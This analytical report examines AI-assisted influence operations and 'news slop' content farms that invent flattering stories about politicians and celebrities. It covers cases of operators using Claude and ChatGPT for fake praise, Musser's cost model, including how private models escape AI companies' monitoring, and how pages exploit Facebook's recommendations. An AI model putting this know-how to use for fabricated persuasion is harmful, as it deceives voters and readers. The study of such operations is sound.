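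A Kenyan case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is even closer to ordinary marketing. One operator had Claude, Anthropic's model, write tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. Many thanked the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others said the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator reused the template word for word to promote retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and could not identify the client, though it thinks the work was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition.

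Kenya already had a market for online praise of politicians. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) describes a network of X accounts that promoted President William Ruto during protests against a finance bill. A marketing firm that employs influencers appeared to be involved.

Some operations use fake views rather than written praise to make a politician look popular. Anthropic banned an account linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and had a setting for how many artificial views each target would receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The platform also produced invented allegations against an opposition politician. Anthropic does not report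 that the prime minister or his staff asked for any of this. BBS pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

All three campaigns gave the impression that many people already liked the politician. That impression could influence voters who want to know what others think, or journalists looking for a public reaction. It could also comfort the politician, especially one who commissioned the campaign and never checked who wrote the approving comments.

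### Crowding out critics

Praise can also crowd out criticism. In May 2024, a group of news organisations published "Rwanda Classified", a series of investigations that included evidence on the suspicious death of the journalist John Williams Ntwali. Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub then found at least 464 accounts flooding discussion of the series with support for President Paul Kagame. According to an article by one of the Hub's researchers, Polity's *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024), the network had produced more than 650,000 messages since January, or about 1,400 per account.

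A network promoting Rwanda's government used ChatGPT and similar tools to mass-produce posts that looked like authentic support, according to Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024). The network also attacked critics. VOA quoted a finding from the Hub's full report, *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024), that seven of the 20 most common hashtags directly implicated Félix Tshisekedi, president of the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo, with phrases such as "TshisekediCriminel".

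The Hub described the network as aligned with the ruling Rwandan Patriotic Front. After a tip from the Hub's researchers, OpenAI banned accounts that had written posts crediting the party with benefiting the country. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) links the accounts to individuals in Rwanda but does not say whether those people worked for the party, the government or a contractor. The activity continued after the bans. Forbidden Stories' *The Kagame regime has maintained its disinformation habit* describes one of the accounts from the Hub's report later posting AI-generated pictures of Tshisekedi and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, on piles of minerals.

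The posts praising Kagame did not need to address the investigation, since somebody searching for news about Ntwali's death might have to scroll past many of them. The operators in the Philippines had a similar aim, and told ChatGPT they wanted to flood the comment sections under news reports. OpenAI thinks they succeeded partially at best. In both countries the praise was mixed with attacks, unlike in Zhanggong. The Philippine and Kenyan campaigns had well-known opponents to attack, while the Chinese district office had no rival party.

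### Improving a reputation abroad

Foreign readers have good reason to discount a government's praise of itself, so operators who want to impress them often invent supporters who seem independent. The practice predates ChatGPT, and Media Manipulation Casebook's *Astroturfing* describes a network of accounts, some of them hijacked, that promoted China's response to COVID-19. Its posts described health workers as heroes and martyrs, and some English-language posts publicised China's gifts of medical supplies to other countries.

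A government can also pay for its image more openly. Rueckert and Pfenniger (2024), in *In the West and online, Rwanda's influence machine keeps churning*, used public records to show that Rwanda had hired at least a dozen public relations firms and lobbyists in the United States and Britain. Operators who hide their client need another way to seem credible.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a think tank that Russian operators created, the "International Burke Institute". Its website gave an address in Israel and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited one, on migration, to a real Australian professor of food science. The institute's most original product was a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably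 and accompanied hostile reports on Western countries.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site, and told the chatbot to hide any signs that they were Russian. OpenAI says the accounts very likely originated in Russia, but does not name a client. It also found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another probable Russian operation, which used the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly the holder of a doctorate from the University of Bergen. There is no credible evidence that Godsin exists, and his photograph matches one of a law student in St Petersburg. The byline appeared on 53 online articles, including one that praised Russia's presence in the Central African Republic. The same ChatGPT user also produced an article arguing that Angola's president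 should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team, so the praise for Angola's president may have been almost incidental.

### Influence for hire

Some companies promote whoever pays them. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, and found that the network changed political sides depending on the customer. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different readers. Its 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo typically supported the country's government. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda but could not confirm who they were. A year earlier, Anthropic had banned a similar service that used Claude to run more than 100 social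 media bots for several clients.

These campaigns can also promote people outside politics. OpenAI's 2026 report covers one on behalf of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. Its content praised Rudnev or criticised the Argentine courts, and some commenters harassed the local edition of *Rolling Stone* for an unflattering article about him. A for-hire operator in Pakistan did part of the work. The operator's instructions included 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. OpenAI did not establish who was paying.

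At least one of the Farage pages still looks more like the work of a content farm than of one of these firms. The pages praised politicians from rival parties, which a firm with several clients might also do, but it would probably keep those clients apart. LKM gave each fake newsroom its own site and tailored its articles to a particular audience, whereas that Farage page mixed politics with celebrity gossip.

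### Few real readers

An operation in the Central African Republic did not have to find an audience because it used a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. According to an investigation cited by Anthropic, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to turn talking points into scripts that supported Wagner and the country's government and attacked France. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required staff to be loyal to the president and to "Russia and its contingent", and recommended which employees to dismiss.

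Anthropic calls this a Russian state-directed operation, a firmer attribution than in most of the other cases. It links the operator to a branch of the Wagner organisation thought to have come under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The station broadcast the material daily on FM, but Anthropic does not say how many people listened.

The table compares this case with the other AI-assisted ones. Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020. It runs from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six, for operations that provoke a policy response or a call to violence.

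| Case | Output found | Audience found | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 2024 | Over 650,000 messages | Nine or fewer replies, likes or shares on posts OpenAI identified; some hashtags in national top ten | Not given |
| Philippines, 2025 | Thousands of comments | Nine or fewer replies, likes or shares; usually none | Two |
| Kenya, 2026 | Tweets in batches of 50 | No real people, according to Anthropic | One |
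| Malaysia, 2026 | About 1,000 fake accounts | Millions of views for one official, according to the operator's own software | Two |
| LKM Company, 2026 | At least 8,913 articles | Little visible engagement with most of them | Two |
| Rudnev, 2026 | Articles and comments | A few hundred followers per page; some articles in regional news outlets | Low four |
| Burke Institute, 2026 | Website, index and social media posts | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low three |
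| Central African Republic, 2026 | Daily radio content | Radio audience of unknown size | Four |

The category numbers are only a rough guide. The Rudnev campaign, which placed a few articles in regional outlets, got a four, and so did the radio station, which broadcast every day. The two AI companies also seem to apply the scale differently. OpenAI gave the Philippine campaign a two for activity on two platforms with little sign of real interest. Anthropic gave a three to a Bangladeshi operation whose videos appeared on three platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels carrying them.

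The scale also doesn't capture everything a client may want. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works well for operations that need to go viral but less well for those that don't need wide exposure. The Rwandan network could have crowded out a critical post even if its own posts got no likes. Its hashtags sometimes reached the top ten on X in Rwanda, though other accounts were using them too. Nobody seems to have measured how much criticism the network displaced.

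Still, these campaigns drew far less engagement on social media than the story about Farage and the 47 dogs, which got 40,000 reactions. One likely reason is that most of them wrote comments, slogans or dull articles, which give people little to enjoy or share. Another is that contractors paid to post 20 times a day can meet their quota without readers. OpenAI thought the Rudnev campaign was designed to fake engagement rather than attract it.

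The sample may also be biased towards failures. Anthropic often sees an operation while its operators are still building it, and says it disrupted several before they could find an audience. A successful campaign might use a model that runs on the operator's own computer, where no AI company would see it. These results therefore don't rule out that fabricated praise of politicians can attract an audience, and the Farage pages are evidence that it can.

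### Supporters and opportunists

Some people praise a government online because they like it. Han (2015), in *Defending the Authoritarian Regime Online*, studied China's "voluntary fifty-cent army", internet users who defend the state without being paid. Other users find it hard to tell them from official commentators, known as the 50c party. King and colleagues collected 128 posts by people accused of belonging to the 50c party. Of these posts, 65% were argumentative or taunted foreign countries, and only 5% were cheerleading, nearly the opposite of what the real commentators wrote. The accused included a comedian, a lawyer and a marketing executive, who were probably all innocent.

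One person in the rural district of Gaibandha ran the Bangladeshi operation, using 29 Claude accounts to invent news in favour of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The operator produced at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines, many of them attacks on the party's opponents, for livestreams aimed at supporters who read poorly. An internal message contained the boast that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the operation. The operator could have been a devoted supporter, a contractor or somebody who wanted views, since any of them might knowingly spread false stories.

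Commercial motives can be hard to separate from political ones. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* (2024) describes accounts that praised Vladimir Putin and several of the region's leaders. Some republished reports from the Russian state broadcaster RT under their own branding, which makes them look like part of a propaganda effort. But two of them, Reconquete TV and Héro d'Afrique, used their profile links to advertise a marketing agency in Burkina Faso that was selling a website builder.

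## What generative AI changes in cost and volume

Companies were running Facebook pages under false local identities before AI could write their posts. Lead Stories mentioned such foreign spam networks in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. BuzzFeed News' *These “Canadian” Websites and Facebook Pages Are Actually Run From Overseas* describes pages that gathered followers with memes about Canadian life and published articles taken from real newspapers. A Romanian-run website called Advocator.ca published a clumsy rewrite of a Toronto Sun story about a "killer" asteroid, and Google News ranked it above the original.

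This business existed before generative AI, so the technology's effect has to be measured against people who were already copying, pasting and editing cheaply.

### Making one story

According to CBC and Radio-Canada journalists quoted in *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit* (Downes, 2026), a company called HTV mass-produced AI content, posted it on one of its Facebook pages and linked to one of its websites, which carried adverts. Investigators have worked out most of the detail from finished posts, so the order of the steps is partly a reconstruction.

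A farm rarely needs a new plot. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) found pages using one template for several public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. Some plots appear on both sides of the Atlantic. One of the British stories claimed that Nigel Farage had saved abandoned baby twins, and Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found pages claiming that the American talk-show host Stephen Colbert had adopted "abandoned" twins. People could always copy a successful plot, but a language model can also help choose one. The operators of DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site posing as an American news outlet, had a model score possible source articles for importance, according to *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025). Somebody still has to decide what to look for, and the farms usually choose whoever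 is in the news. Lavigne told CTV News, for *‘News slop’ accounts targeting Canadians on Facebook with misinformation* (2026), that the accounts use AI to write thousands of fake stories about trending topics.

Even before AI, a find-and-replace command could change the name in a story in seconds. A language model can also change the details around the name, such as the home town, partner and favourite charity. This saves more work as the number of celebrities grows, and Lead Stories has seen more than 500 American celebrities in stories from these pages.

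Operators used to copy their text or rewrite it. Copying was quick but left whole sentences that anyone could find with a search engine, while rewriting took time and a decent command of the reader's language. A model now produces a fluent caption in seconds. Operators still have to write the instructions and check the result, and some skip the checking. DC Weekly published articles that still contained the model's notes to its user, including one explaining that the text favoured Republicans. The head of the Vietnamese firm BeeUp told Vermanen, Druijf and colleagues that nobody checks the posts (*Vietnamese nepnieuwsfabrieken verklaren 70 BN’ers onterecht dood op Facebook*).

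AI may have changed flattering stories most by making pictures easier to produce. A farm that invents a celebrity's death can use any old photograph of the celebrity, but a story about Farage crouching beside a rescued dog needs a picture of something that never happened. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, point out that Photoshop has long made such pictures possible. But each one required a suitable photograph and a skilled editor, while an image generator needs only a one-sentence description. Indicator found some pages posting a single still image as a silent video, because Facebook users like videos.

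Farms usually present these pictures as photographs, but other people who use AI for persuasion don't always hide it. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study in Taiwan and India, found that Indian influencers, consultants and advertisers often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

Generative AI also makes it easier to publish in other languages. Machine translation is older than chatbots, but native speakers used to be able to spot it, so a farm that wanted to pass as local needed somebody who could write the language. Vermanen and colleagues found that most posts on the Dutch-language pages they investigated were AI-generated and translated. BeeUp has about 25 employees, each of whom makes posts for three or four countries, and very few people could write convincing gossip in that many languages unaided.

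AI helps least with the last step, posting the story across many pages. The operators need accounts, plausible page names and followers, and they have to replace whatever Facebook deletes. Lavigne and colleagues found pages that had been set up or renamed in synchronised batches. *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes similar work by a network that attacks Muslims and immigrants and doesn't depend on praise. Its operators created 242 of their 500 Facebook pages in 2026, and all 33 of their websites with known registration dates were registered after November 2025. The Globe Post (2026) reported that a page called "AU News Today" appeared in Australia in mid-February 2026, with political news like that on pages the news agency AFP had identified.

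### 340 pages and 355,296 posts

Lavigne and colleagues began with pages aimed at Canadians and found a network of 340 pages, run mostly from Vietnam, with readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. The stories were about politics, celebrities and sport, and sent readers to fake news websites that carried adverts. This makes the network a content farm. Its use of the same plot for rival politicians fits what Full Fact saw on the British pages.

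The pages have published 355,296 posts since 2025. On the busiest day, 4 May 2026, they published 3,919, or between 11 and 12 per page. The posts have drawn more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares. The median page has 11,000 followers, but that number may overstate its real audience. Vermanen and colleagues sampled the 8.7 million followers of the Dutch-language pages and found that a large share were fake.

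These totals work out at about 1,045 posts per page and 267 interactions per post, but neither average is typical. A page created in April 2026 has had much less time to post than one created in January 2025. The interaction average is even less representative, because a few posts go viral and most do not. Indicator reports that a page called Rachel Unfiltered got more than 200,000 interactions for a false claim that Colbert and Rachel Maddow, a presenter on the news channel MSNBC, were planning a show together. That is about the same as 750 average posts in the network Lavigne and colleagues studied. Just 475 posts with that many interactions would account for the network's entire 95 million. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but the typical post probably got far fewer than 267.

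Average engagement per post also varies a lot between networks. The Dutch-language pages published at least 931,000 posts in two years, which drew 27.3 million reactions and 8.9 million comments, or about 39 per post. This average is not directly comparable with the previous one because it leaves out shares and the Dutch-speaking audience is small.

Lavigne and colleagues also fact-checked 5,894 posts from the pages that present themselves as Canadian news and found that 54%, about 3,200, were false or unsupported. Most of these took a real topic and added an invented quotation or statistic, or a dramatised account of something that never happened. The remaining 46% may also help the business, since a page that is right half the time is harder to dismiss. The 54% rate may not hold for all 355,296 posts, because celebrity fan pages may well invent more than pages imitating a newsroom. It also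 covers falsehoods of every kind, and nobody seems to have counted how many flatter their subjects.

Before generative AI, the Russian operation aimed at the 2016 American election had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The farm produced nearly four times as much on its busiest day. But the Russian figure works out to only two or three pieces per person per week, which is implausibly little for full-time propagandists. Other reports describe a Russian outfit that expected each employee to write 200 comments a shift. The two counts must cover different things, so the contrast with the farm is probably smaller than it looks.

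### What a post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared two ways of producing short propaganda posts. In one, a person writes every post. In the other, a language model drafts the posts, and a person checks each draft and throws away the bad ones. The comparison uses five quantities:

- *w* is the writer's hourly wage.
- *L* is the number of posts the writer can produce by hand in an hour.
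- *α* is how many times faster a person can prompt the model and review a draft than write a post.
- *p* is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit.
- *IC* is the inference cost, meaning the cost of running the model for one draft.

A handwritten post costs *w/L*. A draft costs *w/(αL)* in reviewing time plus *IC* for the model. Since only a share *p* of the drafts are usable, the cost of a usable post is the cost of a draft divided by *p*. The model is therefore cheaper when

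(*w/(αL)* + *IC*) / *p* < *w/L*

If running the model costs almost nothing, this simplifies to *α* > 1/*p*. For example, a worker who has to look at four drafts to find a good one must review drafts more than four times as fast as they could write them.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and speeds of 5 to 25 posts an hour from reports about Russian propaganda outfits, and an *α* of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers using AI. Over 10,000 random draws from these ranges, a handwritten post cost 44 cents on average, and using the model saved money once about 25% of its drafts were usable (95% range: 12% to 51%). This standard is not demanding, since in an experiment Musser cites, 16 of 18 articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, made the point the researchers had asked for. With 75% of drafts usable, an operator would save around $3 million over 10 million posts, with a range of $430,000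 to $9.4 million.

The same formula works for a content farm. Suppose an employee earns $3 an hour, towards the lower end of Musser's range, and can write two stories an hour by hand, so each costs $1.50. Suppose reviewing drafts is six times as fast as writing them, and 75% of the drafts are usable. Generating a story of 500 tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) would have cost 3 cents at the 2023 price of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A usable story then costs ($0.25 + $0.03) / 0.75, or about 37 cents, which is 75% less than writing it by hand. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

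| Assumption | Cost by hand | Cost with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1.50 | $0.37 | 75% |
| The model is free | $1.50 | $0.33 | 78% |
| The model costs ten times as much | $1.50 | $0.73 | 51% |
| The wage is $6 an hour | $3.00 | $0.71 | 76% |
| Reviewing is only twice as fast as writing | $1.50 | $1.04 | 31% |
| Only 25% of drafts are usable | $1.50 | $1.12 | 25% |
| Nobody reviews the drafts | $1.50 | $0.03 | 98% |

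The price of the model makes little difference. Text of GPT-4's quality has become much cheaper since 2023, but even a free model would save only another 4 cents a story. Writing by hand would become the better choice only if a draft cost about 87 cents, or 29 times the 2023 price. The example leaves out the cost of a picture, but that margin leaves plenty of room for it.

Labour matters much more, especially the labour spent on checking. In Musser's sensitivity analysis, nearly all the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from *α*, the speed of reviewing. Wages and writing speed have a large effect on total savings, but hardly any on whether the model is worth using.

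The bottom row may be the most realistic for some farms. Musser thought most propagandists would want a person to approve each post, because a campaign usually depends on consistent messages. A business that only wants clicks can publish the bad drafts with the good ones, and BeeUp does roughly that if its chief executive is right that nobody checks the posts. At the prices in the example, 355,296 stories would cost about $533,000 to write by hand, $133,000 with a model and a reviewer, and $11,000 with a model alone. All three totals are too high for the network Lavigne and colleagues studied, because it often posts the same story many times, but the proportions would be similar.

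AI companies can raise these costs by detecting misuse and closing accounts. Musser estimates that if an operator could use only one model, which was monitored, and 75% of its drafts were usable, the company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make writing by hand cheaper. If the operator could instead download a slightly worse model and run it privately, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts. Flattery is also harder to police than abuse, because a request for a heart-warming story about a politician and a dog looks harmless, and most people who make such requests probably mean no harm.

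Generative AI has also made influence services affordable for many more firms to offer, according to C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). The small marketing agencies in Kenya and the Philippines that wrote praise for politicians in batches fit his account.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

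Musser's figures are estimates, and operators seldom reveal when they started using AI. One exception is DC Weekly, which the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. The site mostly criticised Ukraine and Western governments, so it provides evidence about the economics of fabrication but little about flattering stories.

Wack and colleagues collected nearly everything the site published and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles word for word, mainly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the American right-wing site The Gateway Pundit, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with their own. From that date the wording was new, though the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. One of the first reworded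 articles included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had been unusually quiet for the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate cautious. They could not rule out that something else, such as the budget or staffing, changed at the same time.

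The increase is odd because copying and pasting costs even less than using a language model. The operators had probably been short of articles to copy, since only a few partisan sites published the slant they wanted. With a model to add the slant, they could start from Fox News or Russian-language state media. If so, AI helped mainly by giving them more articles to work from, rather than by making each article cheaper. A farm that can turn any plot into a story about any celebrity has the same advantage.

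Wack and colleagues also report that the range of topics widened. They used a statistical method that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated entropy, which is low when an article covers one topic and high when it is spread evenly over many. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%, though they call it "almost twice". Because entropy was calculated for each article and then averaged, it could rise if articles mixed more topics, even if the site as a whole covered the same subjects as before. The longer list of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage broadened.

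Another test compared June with October, using a model that gave each article a confidence score for mentioning a given subject. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October might explain the increase for guns, but the increases for both guns and crime remained after Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They acknowledge that the operators may not have intended the shift.

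To test whether the writing had become less persuasive, researchers showed articles to 880 Americans, using a measure from the earlier experiment *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* The articles were about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch to AI and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible in both cases. With 20 articles on one subject, the survey could have missed a small loss in persuasiveness. Still, professional propagandists at RT and elsewhere wrote the older articles, so the operators did well to get similar results from a cheap model.

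### Does cheaper production matter?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that an AI-driven increase in false stories should not matter much. False stories were already cheap and plentiful in 2023, and most people read few of them. Those who read a lot do so because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan, and they had no trouble finding material before AI. Attention is also limited, so most of the extra stories will go unseen. In their view, the main constraint is the cost of reaching people, which a language model does little to reduce. Simon and Altay later made a similar case in *Generative AI and elections*.

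Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more than writing for them. Most political campaigns that used AI to praise a politician or government found few real readers. DC Weekly published thousands of AI-written articles, but the stories that spread were just over a dozen carefully crafted inventions. One of these, a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, appeared in tens of thousands of social media posts, and members of the US Congress repeated it. The AI-written articles mainly made the site look like a real newspaper.

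The 2026 volumes do not settle the objection. The network that Lavigne and colleagues describe has drawn 95 million interactions since 2025, but the countries it targets have over a billion inhabitants, so that is less than one interaction for every ten people. The total also doesn't show that people are consuming more false stories than before, since someone who reacts to an invented story about Colbert might otherwise have reacted to an older kind of clickbait. To find out, researchers would need to know how much fabricated material Facebook users saw before and after the farms adopted AI, and probably only Meta could tell them.

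The objection is weaker for content farms than for propagandists for three reasons, the first of which is language. There may have been more false stories in English than anyone could read, but this is much less clear for fake celebrity news in Dutch, Swedish or Hungarian. Lead Stories lists investigations of Vietnamese-run pages aimed at each of those audiences, and at Polish and French readers. BeeUp's chief executive told Vermanen and colleagues that European countries were "fairly easy to exploit". AI makes it practical for one small office to produce stories for several of these countries.

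Simon, Altay and Mercier also treat false stories mainly as support for what readers already believe. They say the broad narrative matters more than the details, which makes demand easy to satisfy. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but the story about the 47 dogs is more like a soap opera episode, and people who enjoyed it may want another the next day. Real animal rescues by politicians are too rare to meet that demand, so someone has to keep inventing new ones.

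The third reason is that production and distribution are not really separate on Facebook. A farm does not pay for each reader, because the feed shows successful posts to people who have never heard of the page, so it can look for readers by publishing more stories. Suppose one story in 1,000 goes viral and earns $500 from adverts. At $1.50 a story, finding a hit costs $1,500 and the farm loses money. At 37 cents a story it costs about $370, and at 3 cents it costs $30. The hit rate and income are invented, but the example shows how cheaper writing could make a farm viable even if readers were no keener on its stories than before.

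The farm's 3,919 posts on 4 May competed for attention that evening with one another and with posts from every other farm using the same cheap tools. As more farms publish, the share of stories that go viral should fall, and the advantage will pass to whoever is best at getting posts in front of people.

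## How the pages find readers and followers

A new Facebook page has no followers, but Facebook may recommend its posts to strangers for free. The owner can also pose as a fan club, buy adverts or followers, or take over a page that already has followers.

### How a post reaches a stranger

Facebook ranks the posts it could show each user and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018) describes four steps. Facebook gathers the available posts (the inventory), collects data about them and the user (the signals), predicts what the user would do with each post, such as comment on it or share it, and turns the predictions into a score. The inventory Mosseri described came from friends, groups and pages the user had chosen to follow, so a page without followers depended on other people to share its posts.

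Facebook now adds many recommended posts to users' feeds from sources they do not follow, which Meta calls "unconnected" posts. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the company selects them by predicting what a user will find interesting or engage with, based partly on what they have recently followed or liked. Someone who has liked a post about Nigel Farage and a few videos of rescue dogs would be an obvious candidate for the story about the 47 dogs, even if they had never heard of the page.

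Early reactions to the post probably matter too. Meta's *Facebook Groups Feed AI system* lists the number of comments and comments per view among the signals for the feed that shows posts from groups. The main feed may work differently, but a ratio like this would explain how a small page can compete with a big one. Suppose 1,000 people see a new page's story and 30 of them comment, while 200,000 people see a newspaper's post and 1,000 comment. The new page has far fewer comments but six times as many per view (3% against 0.5%).

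Comments raise the predictions, so more people see the post and some of them comment too. The spread presumably slows once the post gets beyond people who like its subject. Since the comment signals on Meta's list are simple counts, a reader who writes that the picture is fake may be helping the post spread, unless Meta corrects for this elsewhere. A comment can also revive an old post. Meta says that when Facebook gathers posts from sources a user already follows, it includes old posts with new activity.

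The last step is to turn viewers into followers. Some pages include a direct request, such as an AI-generated soldier telling viewers to "hit that follow button". Nobody seems to have published figures on how often such requests work. Once someone follows a page, its later posts can reach them without a recommendation.

A farm with many pages can also benefit from people who follow none of them, because reacting to one page's story makes Facebook more likely to recommend similar stories from the others. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) describe something similar in their own feeds. After they clicked on AI-generated images for their research, Facebook began recommending more of them, on unrelated themes and from pages they didn't follow.

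### How much of the feed comes from strangers

DiResta and Goldstein found in Meta's quarterly reports that recommended posts rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. They cite a leaked 2022 memo in which Facebook's president planned such changes, apparently to compete with TikTok. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) gives a share of 39.0% for January to March 2026 and 36.6% for April to June, but one lower quarter isn't enough to show that the growth has ended.

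The table shows where Americans' feed views came from between April and June 2026, leaving out adverts.

| Source of the post | Share of all views | Posts with an outside link, as a share of all views |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Friends | 20.2% | 0.3% |
| Pages and public profiles the user follows | 14.8% | 0.5% |
| Groups the user has joined | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| Other | 13.8% | 0.0% |

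Recommended posts got about two and a half times as many views as posts from pages and public profiles that people followed. Being recommended may therefore be worth more to a content farm than having followers.

The right-hand column helps explain why so many farms put their links in the comments. About one in 200 views of recommended posts was of a post with a link, compared with about one in 30 for posts from followed pages and profiles. Posts with links fell from just under 13% of all views in Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) to 1.1% in the latest figures. These figures don't show whether Facebook shows links to fewer people or people post fewer of them. Either way, a farm that wants strangers to see its posts has good reason to lead with a picture. DiResta and Goldstein saw a page called "Love God &God Love You" switch from posting mostly links to large numbers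 of photos. They suspect that operators thought the recommendation system favoured one type of post over the other.

The 20 most widely viewed posts in the same quarter accounted for only about 0.03% of views, because Facebook gives each user a different feed. That suits a business that produces hundreds of stories for separate groups of fans and doesn't need any one story to reach a wide audience.

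### Pictures that ask for a reply

DiResta and Goldstein's study is the fullest early account of pages that grew by posting AI-generated pictures. It covers 125 pages, each with at least 50 such images. To find them, the researchers searched for captions that many pages had copied, looked at connected pages, followed tips from Facebook users who hunt for AI images, and checked their own feeds. They identified the images by eye, from mistakes such as a third hand and from long runs of pictures in the same style. In April 2024, the median page had 81,000 followers. The mean was higher, at 146,681, because some pages were very large.

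Most of the common subjects did not involve famous people. Houses or cabins appeared on 43 pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13. Many pictures showed an invented person next to something they had supposedly made, with a caption such as "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks." These posts asked readers for praise instead of praising somebody, and many readers gave it. Posts with the cake caption collected more than a million interactions in about three months. A picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs and captioned "Made it with my own hands!", got 209,000 reactions and over 4,000 comments.

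The most successful image, of a kitchen, came from a page that had previously been about cooking. It received 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions in the third quarter of 2023. The view count is public only because Meta publishes it for the 20 most viewed posts each quarter. At the kitchen image's rate of one interaction for every 21 views, the 44,000 reactions and comments on the story about the 47 dogs would imply roughly 900,000 views, but a post about Farage could easily have a very different ratio.

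DiResta and Goldstein divided the pages into three groups. "Spam" pages sent readers to outside websites or had suspicious follower growth. "Scam" pages sold products that didn't exist, used false identities, or had been stolen or sold. The remaining "other creators" posted unlabelled AI images without clear signs of manipulation. Goldstein said in an article carried by LAist, a Los Angeles news site, that many pages had no clear financial motive and were probably run by people who had found a good way to get engagement.

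The sample isn't representative. Identifying images by eye catches careless operators more often than careful ones, and most of the captions were in English. The study also predates most of the known stories about kind politicians. It does show that pages could gather very large audiences with AI-generated pictures before Farage appeared in them.

### Borrowing a celebrity's fans

A fan page can attract people who already care about its subject. The owner of a Dolly Parton page, for example, doesn't have to persuade anyone to like her, and Facebook may already have a record of who does.

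Lead Stories monitors at least 300 pages aimed at Americans, which have run stories about public figures from the rapper 50 Cent to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. In one flattering template, reused with various celebrities, the celebrity pays off children's school lunch debts.

Fake fan pages can credit the same good deed to people with almost nothing in common. *Beware Of Fake Fan Pages Spreading False Stories About Your Favorite Celebrities* (Duke, 2025) describes posts published after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025. The posts falsely claimed that Elton John, Dolly Parton, the football coach Sam Pittman, the motorcycle racer Marc Márquez and others had honoured Kirk by calling for a moment of silence or attending his funeral. The pages promoting the stories targeted fans of Elton John and of college football teams.

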